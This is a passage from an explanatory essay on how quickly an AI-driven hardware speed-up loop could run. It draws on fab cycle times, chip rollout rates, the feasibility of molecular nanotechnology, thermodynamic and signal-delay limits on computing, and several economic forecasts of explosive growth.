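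A cheaper option is to let a few urgent wafers go to the front of every queue. If more than half of the 12 weeks a wafer spends in the fab is waiting, these could be finished in under six weeks. This would work well for experiments and for the first chips of a new design. It can't work for a whole production run, because the urgent wafers save time only by going ahead of others.

### Trials, robots and the remaining floor

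Developing a new process takes many rounds of wafers. Suppose it takes ten, each depending on the results of the last. At 12 weeks a round, engineers would spend 2.3 years waiting for wafers, or a little over a year with priority lots. They can also run only the steps they are changing, which may take days instead of weeks, but they then miss faults that appear only in a complete chip.

Testing more variants in each round could reduce the number of rounds. If the engineers got what they needed in five six-week rounds, the wait would be seven months, about a quarter of the original. But the remaining rounds would still have to run one after another.

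Robots would probably save the most time in building fabs and installing machines, where people still do much of the work. They would save less inside a working fab, since automatic carriers already move the wafers. The difference in construction time between Arizona and Taiwan suggests that some of that time is avoidable, but there would first have to be many robots capable of building a fab. The supply of chipmaking machines could then become the limit, since thousands of suppliers would all have to speed up.

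If a chip needs 700 steps that average half an hour each, processing takes 350 hours, or about two weeks, even if the wafer never waits between steps. Some of these steps are hard to speed up. For example, engineers can grow or anneal a film faster at a higher temperature, but the heat may cause impurities to spread out of place in parts of the chip they have already made. The light-sensitive coating needs a certain dose of light, so faster printing requires a brighter source or a more sensitive coating, and more sensitive coatings tend to print rougher lines.

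Better processes can also remove steps. With EUV, for example, one exposure could replace several made with the older light, along with the etching and cleaning between them. Halving the number of steps would cut the two weeks to one. But it's hard to see how anything like today's methods, which build a chip one layer at a time, could cut that to an hour.

The physical half of the 36-month example could therefore be much shorter. If the researchers cut it from 18 months to six, the whole generation would take a little over six months, nearly six times as fast as at the start. They would have a good chance of doing this for a new design or even some new processes, where queues and repeated trials cause much of the delay. It would be harder for a fab or a new kind of machine, because many different companies have to deliver something first.

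### When there are enough chips to matter

A new kind of chip barely speeds up research until many have been made. TSMC began high-volume production at 2 nanometres in the last quarter of 2025. Two quarters later, the process accounted for only 3% of the company's wafer revenue, while the 3-nanometre process, by then more than three years old, accounted for 30%. Newer wafers generally cost more, so the 2-nanometre share of wafers sold was probably even smaller.

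Suppose a company runs its digital researchers on 100,000 chips, and a new chip lets them think twice as fast. If it receives 5,000 new chips a month, and each replaces an old one, only 5% of its researchers are faster after the first month. After six months 30% are, and the company gets 1.3 times as much thinking done as before. Replacing all the old chips takes 20 months.

If the designers then produce a better chip every six months, each generation will reach only a minority of the company's computers. Shortening the design loop therefore helps less and less unless the fabs also produce more chips, which requires building more fabs or making the existing ones more productive. Research also competes for chips with paying customers, whose demand TSMC already can't meet.

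The company could get more out of its early chips by giving them to the digital researchers whose results the others are waiting for. If each researcher needs 50 chips, the first month's delivery is enough to run 100 of them at double speed. The whole project might then speed up by much more than 5%, provided their results depend on thinking and not on the next batch of wafers.

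## Nanotechnology as a faster way to manufacture

A chip takes weeks to pass through a fab, and a fab takes years to build. If machines could place atoms exactly where a design called for them and copy themselves, both times might shrink to hours or days. Leitl and Yudkowsky both connected this idea with the speed-up loop early on, in the 1990s. The copying could be fast enough even on fairly cautious assumptions. But nobody has built such a machine, and the evidence is weakest for building the first one, which people would have to do without help from existing ones.

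### From proteins to computers

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed these machines in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He later renamed his goal molecular manufacturing because the word "nanotechnology" had come to cover much of ordinary materials science.

Drexler's main evidence comes from living cells. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins small molecules in the order specified by a strand of RNA. It is a programmable machine about 20 nanometres across, and it works despite heat and quantum uncertainty. *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2023), a later edition of the book, describes a route from ribosomes to computers in roughly four steps.

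1. Engineers use calculations to design a protein machine that can hold a small molecule against a chosen spot on a larger one, so that the two bond there.
2. Bacteria make the proteins, which then assemble themselves, as the parts of some viruses do in a test tube.
3. These machines build tougher ones from materials such as diamond. The tougher machines include "assemblers", which can make almost any stable structure, including more assemblers.
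4. The assemblers make computers.

Drexler expected the smallest computers to be mechanical. A simple one, with parts a few atoms wide, would fit into a hundredth of a cubic micrometre. With a billion bytes of storage, it would be about as big as a bacterium. Its signals would move 100,000 times more slowly than those in the electronics of the day but travel only a millionth as far, so they would arrive in a tenth of the time. Electronic computers made by assemblers would be thousands, or perhaps hundreds of thousands, of times faster than those of 1986.

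These speeds are less impressive now, because clock rates have risen about 1,000-fold since the mid-1980s. The gain in density would still be enormous, and it would also make minds faster by shortening the distance messages travel between processors.

Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) replaced the free-floating assembler with a factory that fits on a desk. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes it as a system of about one kilogram that takes in a solution of small molecules and passes them through ten stages. Each stage joins the parts it receives into bigger ones, using larger and slower machines than the stage before. The factory makes about a kilogram of product an hour, so if it could make all its own parts, it could copy itself in about an hour.

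### Sixty doublings to a tonne

In 1986, Drexler estimated how long a replicator would take to copy itself, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote in full. He assumed that a robot arm could place a million atoms a second, because a fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules a second. He thought the whole replicator would contain under 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to be safe. One arm would then build a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. At that rate, a single replicator would become more than 68 billion after 36 doublings, which would take ten hours.

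The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the final mass divided by the starting mass. A trillionth of a gram is about the mass of a bacterium, and a tonne is 10¹⁸ times as much:

log₂(10¹⁸) ≈ 60

| Time to make one copy | Basis | From a trillionth of a gram to a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | Drexler's 1986 estimate | 17 hours |
| 1 hour | The factory in *Nanosystems* | 2½ days |
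| 1 day | Illustration | 2 months |
| 1 month | Illustration | 5 years |
| 58 days | A billion atoms, placed at 200 a second | 9½ years |

The last row uses the speed of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along fibres inside cells. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, which presents biology as evidence for very small, fast machines, gives kinesin's top speed as 200 steps a second. That is slow compared with the fastest enzymes, and an arm limited to that speed would make replication slower than building a fab.

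At the density of diamond, a tonne would be enough for about 300 quadrillion of Drexler's bacterium-sized computers. The copying would have to happen only once, because with enough factories in place, each new computer design would need only one production cycle. The six-month minimum in the earlier examples would then fall to hours, and ten doublings of speed could take just under four years, as in Yudkowsky's series.

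Materials and energy would eventually stop the doubling. Suppose placing each pair of carbon atoms wasted five electronvolts, about the energy one simulated tool needed to release a pair. A factory making a kilogram an hour would then give off 5.6 kilowatts of heat. A million tonnes of factories copying themselves in an hour would need 5.6 terawatts, more than all the world's power stations produce on average.

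Replication could also be incomplete. If a machine made 99% of its own parts but needed one control chip from a conventional fab, the machines could multiply only as fast as the fab supplied chips. A supply of 1,000 chips a month would limit growth to 1,000 new machines a month, however quickly the machines made everything else.

### What a day's lead could be worth

In 2008, Yudkowsky explained how nanotechnology might arrive gradually through partial replication. Countries would build machines that made 25% of themselves, then 50%, then 90%, so no country would suddenly pull ahead. He worried about what would happen next if several countries had mature nanotechnology and one developed working emulations a day before the others.

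If nanotechnology came before emulation, the first emulations might run at 10,000 times human speed. In an hour, they would live through about a year and might improve themselves to 100,000 times human speed. The next hour would give them more than ten years, perhaps enough to reach a million times human speed and start work on enhancing their intelligence. If emulation came first, the earliest emulations might run at a hundredth of human speed and give their owners no special advantage.

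He did not believe this story in detail, and expected that somebody would first use such powerful computers to create a dangerous AI. His broader point was that a group becomes harder to catch up with once it no longer depends on outside suppliers. Today, a better battery demonstrated in a laboratory may get a news article but never reach production. If factories could rebuild everything at once, the same demonstration could shift the balance of power within minutes.

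This account assumes nanotechnology, so it can't show that nanotechnology is likely. Yudkowsky himself thought Drexler was too generous in *Nanosystems* to assume that any failed component would fail visibly, immediately and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in their machines and still have to do an immense amount of work to find mistakes. Hanson doubted that the change would be sudden. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, he compared a sudden change to a helicopter picking up hikers and carrying them to a distant valley.

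### Smalley's objections

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes him as saying in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". He argued that an assembler would need many fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, but that the fingers would be too fat to fit because they are made of atoms too. He also argued that the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

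*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters in which the two men debated whether such machines could work. Drexler replied to Smalley that he had never proposed fingers that grip individual atoms, and that enzymes and ribosomes work without them. An assembler would instead hold a whole reactive molecule and bring it to the right place, while the atoms inside stayed attached to their neighbours.

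Smalley took up the comparison with enzymes. He wrote that enzymes work in water and cannot make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel, and he asked what an enzyme-like tool would do without water. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would do what water and random motion do in a cell, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were needed. Engineers would pick only reactions that worked under these conditions. In his last letter, Smalley accused Drexler of retreating into a "pretend world". He argued that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions that would work reliably was probably "a very, very short list".

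Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. Smalley's claim about water was also too broad, since engineers have modified enzymes to work in conditions very different from those in a living cell. But the number of workable reactions matters a lot, and neither man could settle that by argument. Drexler needed reactions that would build stiff, three-dimensional parts and almost never fail. He cited calculations to show that such reactions existed, but Smalley wanted to see the chemistry.

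### The National Academies review

The US Congress had meanwhile asked for an official assessment of building things from molecules. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) drew a distinction that the two letter-writers had mostly passed over. Self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves, already works for materials and simple devices. But it can't correct errors, so the chance of a fault rises with the number of parts until almost every product is defective.

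Drexler's machines would need far lower error rates. Freitas and Merkle quote his figure of one error in a trillion operations. If each operation placed one atom, about one in 1,000 replicators with a billion atoms each would contain a mistake. At one error in a million, which would be very good for ordinary chemistry, each replicator would contain about 1,000 mistakes. Low error rates are possible. Drexler points out that some cells copy DNA with less than one error in 100 billion steps, but they use extra machinery to proofread the copy.

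The committee concluded that the speed, error rates, efficiency and range of reactions of molecular manufacturing "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", but it did not call the technology impossible. It mainly objected that the necessary tools existed only as computer models. A calculation can show that a structure would be stable, but not how to build it. The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets, published 54 years before a rocket reached orbit, and to present-day studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

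It also considered a route through existing factories. If chip makers kept halving the size of the smallest printed feature every five years, they would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years, around 2046. But silicon transistors would stop working before they got that small.

### Ten months with a diamond

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) describes one attempt to carry out the plan, from the viewpoint of a computational physicist. In the early 2000s, Freitas and Merkle started a collaboration to build a nanofactory. They expected to place atoms on diamond, assemble complex structures and run many assembly lines in parallel by 2023, and to sell nanofactories by 2030.

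Almost all the work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool was a small cage of carbon with two germanium atoms at its tip, which held the pair. Lowering the pair onto the surface was easy, because the atoms released energy as they bonded. But the pair was then bonded to both the surface and the tool, and tended to come away with the tool when it was withdrawn. In the simulations the germanium tool failed four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a better simulation, but titotal finds this hard to believe. The tools could also fuse with one another or pick up stray hydrogen, so running many side by side would be difficult.

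Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection applied again in a more precise form. Drexler was right that the tool didn't need to grip each atom separately, but it still had to release the pair of atoms.

The only experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, never got as far as testing the tool. Moriarty had been a critic of the project before he joined it. His instrument, an atomic force microscope, probes a surface with a very sharp tip. After ten months, his team had only a few blurred images of diamond. On silicon, researchers can often repair a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, restore it there and bring it back. They changed to silicon and used a tip to flip a tiny mechanical switch.

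This project shows that years of careful calculation can leave out a problem that stops a plan. It doesn't show that atomically precise manufacturing is impossible, because it is one underfunded project with one difficult material.

### What researchers have built

Some parts of Drexler's route have gone much better than others.

**Probe microscopes.** In 1990, IBM researchers spelled the company's name by sliding xenon atoms across a surface. By 2003, a team had moved selected silicon atoms with mechanical force alone. The National Research Council describes how Australian researchers placed single phosphorus atoms in a silicon crystal by removing chosen hydrogen atoms from a protective layer. These are all patterns on a surface, and Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet used probes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

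DNA strands can be designed to fold into shapes such as cubes, spheres and flasks, and one team used a DNA device to target tumours in mice. British chemists made a molecular arm, not made of DNA, that picks up another molecule, swings it across and sets it down in response to changes in the liquid's acidity. The arm moves molecules as an assembler would, but it carries only one kind of molecule between two positions.

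Progress has been greatest in protein design. In 1986 Drexler wrote that the best programs could not predict how a natural protein would fold. Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now do this routinely, and David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. Drexler had argued that designing a protein to fold predictably should be easier than predicting how a natural one folds, and he correctly expected both to succeed.

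Nothing in this field yet builds stiff, complex objects under program control, let alone copies of itself. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found that fields such as DNA nanotechnology were active, but that academics paid little explicit attention to atomically precise manufacturing itself. So progress in those fields may not lead to an assembler unless somebody sets out to build one.

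Past forecasts have been poor. In 1986 Drexler expected nanotechnology to sweep the world within ten to fifty years, a window that closes in 2036. By 1995 his rough estimate was 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed 2010 at the latest. In 2023 titotal guessed it would take at least 60 more years at the current rate of research, if it happens at all.

### Would faster researchers get there sooner?

The least supported step is the move from soft biological machines to ones that can build with stiff materials. Bacteria already copy themselves in under an hour, so fast replication is possible in some form, and protein design now works. But nobody has demonstrated a set of reactions that could build a rigid three-dimensional machine. Without such reactions, there would be no rigid machines to replicate and no way to use them to make dense computers.

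Thinking faster would help engineers search for such reactions by simulation, but they would still have to test the results. In one comparison, GW, one of the most accurate methods physicists can use on real crystals, was off by about 8% for diamond's band gap, the range of energies that its electrons cannot have. A small error in energy can reverse a prediction about whether a tool will release its atoms or pull them back up.

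Nanotechnology experiments might speed up far more than those in a fab. The Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability*, a chapter by supporters of nanotechnology, argues that work with the first molecular manipulators would go reasonably quickly because single chemical steps can take only seconds. Moriarty's ten months seem to contradict this, but much of the difficulty lay in preparing tips and surfaces, which robots and faster researchers could do more quickly. If the project needed 10,000 experiments, each depending on the last, they would take 27 years at one a day and about 14 months at one an hour. Once the experiments could go no faster, even infinitely fast thought could save time only by making some of them unnecessary.

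In the comments on titotal's essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether a million superintelligent AIs could build a nanofactory in a few years. He guessed there was about a 50% chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only a 5% chance of one made of diamond-like material, since a merely adequate material would probably be easier to find. He thought the AIs might build a specialised automated laboratory in less than a year, or a couple of years at most, if a whole country cooperated. titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck and thought the laboratory alone would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his number and suspected that titotal had done the same.

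They disagree mostly about how many experiments remain, and nobody has got far enough to estimate that number. Until somebody does, the digital researchers in the speed-up loop would have to run on chips from ordinary fabs, and nanotechnology would help only after those chips had already made the researchers much faster.

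## Physical limits on faster computers

Computers with today's kind of transistor can probably double their energy efficiency only seven or eight more times. Thermodynamics would allow about 20 doublings, but only with devices that nobody yet knows how to mass-produce. The top speed of a single mind would rise much more slowly than efficiency, because a faster mind needs a smaller machine, which is harder to cool.

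Heat already limits chips and stopped clock rates from rising, so the remaining room for improvement is usually measured in energy per operation. A chip that uses half as much energy per operation can do twice as many operations per second before it overheats.

### The minimum energy for a calculation

An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Three of its four possible inputs therefore give the same output, 0, and nobody can work back from a 0 to the input that produced it. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that lost information of this kind must end up in the surroundings as heat. The minimum for each erased bit, called Landauer's limit, is

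kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 degrees on this scale, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An experiment confirmed the principle in 2012 (Markov 2014, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*).

Cooling the computer lowers the limit but saves no energy overall. At four degrees above absolute zero, the limit is 75 times lower, but even a perfect refrigerator would need 74 joules to pump each joule of heat to room temperature.

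Current chips use far more energy than the minimum. Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt data centre built around its latest chip, Rubin, can do 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second on four-bit numbers. That is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, or 25 million times Landauer's limit for one bit. Part of the gap comes from the transistors. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, calculate that a modern transistor uses 3 to 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules each time it switches, which is more than 10,000 times the limit. The rest arises because one operation uses about 1,800 times as much energy as switching one transistor once, and some of that energy is used in the wires.

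Quantum mechanics also limits how often a system with a given amount of energy can change its state. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd uses this limit to calculate that a one-kilogram computer could do at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, if it could use all its mass as energy for computing. That is too far beyond any practical machine to affect the speed-up loop.

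### Seven doublings or twenty

The most careful estimate for conventional chips is in Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). (CMOS is the standard way of building digital circuits.) They added the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. They assumed that a four-bit operation would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors. Each switch would use roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit, because a transistor working at the limit would constantly make errors.

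Ho and colleagues drew many random values from ranges like these and got a typical maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. After adjusting for the 16-bit numbers used by Nvidia's H100, a leading chip at the time, that is about 207 times the H100's efficiency, or 7.7 doublings. They give a range of 50 to 1,000 times, or between about six and ten doublings.

Newer chips have barely changed this. Nvidia's figures for a Rubin data centre leave room for a 180-fold improvement with 16-bit numbers, and a 340-fold improvement with four-bit ones, before reaching the same limit. This comparison slightly understates recent progress, because the data centre's power includes cooling and other equipment, while the H100's figure covers only the chip.

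In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) adopt the estimate of about two orders of magnitude for today's technology, then ask what would happen if chips approached Landauer's limit. An operation that turns two eight-bit numbers into one has to erase at least eight bits. They round this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10¹³, so a little over six orders of magnitude would remain, or 20 to 22 doublings.

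That is probably too generous for ordinary digital logic. Mamaluy and colleagues put the minimum energy for reliable switching at about 100kT, which is 144 times Landauer's limit. If each of the ten erasures used that much energy, seven of the doublings would be lost. AI might regain some of them, because neural networks can tolerate occasional errors.

| Limit | Improvement left | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
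| Conventional chips, compared with the H100 | 207-fold | 7.7 |
| Conventional chips, compared with Rubin (four-bit) | 340-fold | 8.4 |
| Ten erasures per operation, each at 100kT | 20,000-fold | 14 |
| Ten erasures per operation, each at Landauer's limit | 3 million-fold | 21.5 |

Computing per dollar can improve somewhat more than computing per joule. Ho and colleagues calculated that a $30,000 H100 would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If chips became free and electricity prices stayed the same, computing would be 11 times cheaper even with no gain in efficiency. Including the 207-fold gain in efficiency, computing per dollar could double about 11 times.

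Some of these doublings will happen before the loop starts. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, finds that the efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled every two years. If that continued and digital researchers took over chip research in ten years, five of the seven or eight doublings left in conventional chips would already have happened, leaving only two or three.

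### The top speed of one mind

Chips that run more minds on the same power don't necessarily run any of them faster, and the two goals can conflict. Markov reports that circuits running at very low voltages may use a hundredth of the energy, but they switch more slowly.

Distance also limits speed, because light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100. Sandberg (1999) pointed out in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that the faster a mind runs, the longer any delay seems to it. A very fast mind therefore has to be compact, which makes its heat harder to remove.

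As a rough calculation, suppose a signal takes 10 milliseconds to cross a brain. In a machine, a signal travelling at half the speed of light would cover 1,500 kilometres in that time. Running the same mind a million times as fast would leave only 10 nanoseconds for the crossing, so the machine could be at most 1.5 metres wide.

The heat limit is calculated by assuming that the mind needs 10¹⁶ operations a second at human speed. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives this as its central estimate, which could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and a detailed emulation might need far more. The calculation also assumes that the machine is a cube that can shed 86 watts from each square centimetre of its surface, as an H100 does. The table gives the highest speed each limit allows, as a multiple of human speed.

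| Width of the cube | Limit from signal delay | Limit from heat, Rubin's efficiency | Limit from heat, best conventional chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 1.5 million | 7,200 | 2.4 million |
| 6 metres | 250,000 | 260,000 | 87 million |
| 30 metres | 50,000 | 6.5 million | 2.2 billion |

With Rubin's efficiency, the best cube would be about six metres wide, where both limits allow roughly 250,000 times human speed. It would use 180 megawatts to run one mind. With the best conventional chips, the best cube would be 85 centimetres wide and reach about 1.8 million times human speed. So more than eight doublings of efficiency would raise the top speed by fewer than three doublings.

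A mind that runs twice as fast needs a machine half as wide, which has only a quarter of the surface for shedding heat. The machine also does twice as many operations a second, so each operation must use an eighth as much energy to keep the machine from overheating. The same relationship makes the top speed less sensitive to the assumptions. For example, cooling the machine 100 times as well, perhaps by pumping liquid through all of it, would raise the top speed less than fivefold.

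Today's networks would limit this mind long before the speed of light did. One hop across the LineShine supercomputer takes 1.07 millionths of a second, which would limit it to about 9,000 times human speed. Engineers have a lot of room to improve on that.

Signal travel time limits how much extra processors can speed up a computation, even if the processors give off no heat. In t steps, a signal can reach about t³ processors in three-dimensional space, and each can do at most t steps, so together they can do at most about t⁴ steps. A task that takes one processor a trillion steps therefore needs at least about 1,000 steps on any three-dimensional machine, and 10,000 on a flat chip. Markov credits this argument to a 1988 paper by David Fisher and considers it one of the few reasonably tight limits on computing.

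Fast researchers would also have to live close to their colleagues. According to a summary of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to talk without a noticeable delay. At 250,000 times, the limit is 60 metres, and a signal sent around the world would seem to take about nine hours.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer loses information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards, so in principle it could use less energy than the limit. In the 1970s, Charles Bennett showed how such a machine can run any program without needing excessive memory for leftover data.

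*Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) shows that the best reversible designs lose less energy per step only by taking each step more slowly. A conventional computer's total speed can grow only with its surface area A, because heat escapes through the surface, while a reversible computer's total speed can grow with √(AV), where V is its volume.

If both machines become ten times as wide, the conventional one can do 100 times as many operations a second and the reversible one 316 times as many. But the reversible machine has 1,000 times the volume, so each part works at about a third of its earlier speed. Reversible computing would therefore suit a large population of slower minds much better than one very fast mind. It could help research that is easily divided among many minds, but it would contribute little to Yudkowsky's series.

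Nobody has built a large reversible computer that saves energy. Markov describes superconducting circuits that used less energy than Landauer's limit, but they worked at four degrees above absolute zero and apparently couldn't be scaled up. He also points out that ordinary chips lose 30–60% of their energy in wires and the circuits that boost signals along them, and that reversible logic would not reduce this loss.

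### Why a nearby limit slows the loop

An accelerating feedback loop progresses fastest just before it reaches its limit. Forethought explains that a higher limit therefore allows both more total progress and a higher peak rate of progress.

The effect is large even in a slow version of the loop. In the earlier case, where connections between chips limit speed and only the researchers' thinking gets faster, the first doubling takes four years and each later one takes about 17.5% less time than the one before. Seven doublings take 17 years, and the last takes 15 months. Twenty doublings take 22 years, and the last takes less than six weeks. The additional 13 doublings take only about five and a half more years but turn a moderate acceleration into a very rapid one.

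This calculation assumes that the returns to research stay constant until progress hits the limit, but they would probably fall earlier. Suppose they start at two and stay proportional to the number of doublings left. They reach one, the threshold for acceleration, when half the doublings are gone. With seven doublings available, the loop would stop accelerating by the time computers were 11 times as fast. With 20, it could continue accelerating until they were about 1,000 times as fast.

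Gains in energy efficiency already show signs of slowing. Based on Sharma's power figures, a Rubin chip does only 1.2 to 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as an H100, which came out about four years earlier. The historical trend would have given nearly a fourfold gain. Nvidia has put much more of its effort into four-bit arithmetic, which Rubin does almost nine times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. That made sense for AI, but designers can't keep cutting the number of bits.

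Computers can also improve in ways besides arithmetic. Nvidia says Rubin systems can produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation, with much of the benefit coming from faster memory and connections. Better programs could also reduce the number of operations each thought requires. When chips stop improving, companies can still make more of them. Davidson and colleagues estimate that solar power on Earth could support about 300,000 times as much AI computing as now. That would be another 18 doublings in the amount of thinking, but it wouldn't make the thinking faster.

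### Moving to a new technology

Getting past the first seven or eight doublings would take a change of technology. Ho and colleagues left analogue circuits, light-based connections between chips, processors that calculate inside their memory, carbon nanotube wires and reversible logic out of their estimate. Molecular computers of the kind Drexler proposed would also fall outside it.

Mamaluy and colleagues favour analogue circuits for AI. A digital multiplication takes thousands of switching events, while an analogue circuit could do it by moving electric charge a handful of times. That could cut the energy per operation to between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹³ joules. But analogue circuits would need transistors with different strengths from today's, such as a smooth response to small voltage changes, and engineers often don't yet know which characteristics they want. The US Department of Energy aims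 to make microelectronics 100 times as efficient within ten years and 1,000 times within twenty. Efficiency would have to double between six and seven times in the first decade and about three times in the second.

Engineers have got around supposed limits before. Standard optics suggested that light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres couldn't print features much smaller than 70 nanometres. Chip makers still used it for processes named 45, 22 and eventually 14 nanometres, by distorting the masks to compensate for the blur. But forecasts have also been too optimistic. Markov recalls that the industry's roadmap once predicted processors running at 10 billion cycles a second when real ones reached only three or four billion.

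A new technology would have to compete with conventional chips, which the industry has been improving for more than 60 years, and it could take decades to develop, as EUV lithography did. Suppose the doubling time starts at two years and each generation of conventional chips takes at least six months. The loop would then use up seven doublings in five and a half years. If a replacement took 15 years to reach mass production despite the researchers' faster thinking, the loop would stall for almost a decade, even if work on the replacement began on the first day.

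## Forecasts for the whole loop

Most models that combine software research, chip research and manufacturing predict that progress would accelerate once AI did all the research. In these models, the speed-up loop is probably not the first to start. The software loop needs no new chips, so it could multiply the pace of AI research before a new chip reached customers, even if work on the chip's design began on the first day. Most of the models count how many researchers a computer can run, not how fast each one thinks, so they are only an indirect test of Yudkowsky's series.

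### Three loops with different delays

Forethought separates the software loop from two hardware loops. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research that companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML now do, and existing factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories. The speed-up loop works mainly through chip technology, because another factory adds chips without making them faster.

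Forethought gives a rough probability that each loop would accelerate once AI had taken over all of its work.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating alone | Chance together with the loops above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to change factories and make chips | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 90% |

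The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. Chip production is the most likely because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which already puts returns at one, the threshold for acceleration. Any improvement in the robots' design then pushes returns above one, unless raw materials become much harder to extract. Software lacks this advantage because each improvement requires a new idea.

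If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate on its own would be 82.5%. Forethought's estimate is lower, at 75%, which suggests that it expects the same problems to affect both loops. All these probabilities leave out regulation and conflict, so they are not the chance that an explosion will actually happen.

Forethought describes three ways the loops could follow one another. In the gradual version, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate progress, which starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and slowly speeds up as robots and new factories are added. In the bumpy version, software improves about 1,000-fold before its progress slows, and the hardware loops start later and build slowly. In the rapid version, software improves at least a million-fold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in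 chipmaking before the software gains run out.

Progress could eventually become very fast in all three. Forethought measures progress by effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently programs use it. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, or 1,000-fold in three years. If it doubled every day, it would grow that much in ten days. As evidence that hardware could grow so quickly, Forethought points out that fruit fly populations, and therefore the number of fly brains, can double in days. This comparison is weak, as Forethought partly admits, because people can't run programs of their choice on a fly's brain.

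### Research fields that speed one another up

A loop that is too weak to accelerate alone may still accelerate if other loops reinforce it. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues model an economy in which progress in one research field makes researchers in other fields more productive. For example, better chips help software researchers, and better software helps chip designers. The model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns.

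A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose each doubling of software leads to another 0.7 doublings of software, and likewise for hardware. Progress in either field alone would fade, with successive gains of 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34 doublings. Now suppose each doubling in one field also leads to 0.4 doublings in the other. If both fields double at once, each then gains 1.1 doublings, then 1.21, then 1.33, so progress accelerates even though neither field has become better at improving itself.

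Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. With software research fully automated and only 5% of the work automated in other sectors, the simulation reached a singularity within six years. They also found that tasks AI can't yet do need not prevent a singularity, as long as automation spreads fast enough. The pace of automation is therefore the key assumption, since a share that stayed at 5% would be a very different case from one that soon rose to 50%.

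Growth could not actually become infinite after six years, since any minimum generation time rules that out. The simulation is better evidence that hardware research could contribute a lot to an explosion long before AI did most of that research. AI's patchy record in chip research is therefore somewhat less of an obstacle than it looks, though the factories would still have to make whatever the researchers designed.

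### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson reaches a fast forecast without modelling chip research. In his 2008 essay *Economics of the Singularity*, he compares the long periods of fairly steady growth in human history. The hunter-gatherer economy took a few hundred thousand years to double, the farming economy took about 900 years, and the industrial economy takes about 15. Each transition made growth 60 to 250 times as fast. If another transition of that size began today, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to between three weeks and three months.

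He considers emulation the most likely cause. Factories can already make machines quickly, but a skilled worker takes over twenty years to raise and train. Once a worker is a program, a company can add another by buying a computer and copying the program onto it. Labour then grows as fast as factories can make computers.

Output that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, and output that doubles every three weeks grows more than 100,000-fold. Most of this growth would be in the number of workers and machines, so the forecast doesn't depend on each emulation thinking faster than the last. But an economy that keeps doubling every three months has to double its chipmaking capacity about that often, and a new fab now takes three to five years to reach full output. Hanson's figure therefore includes a large speed-up in construction and chipmaking, which he infers from history without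 explaining how each step would get faster.

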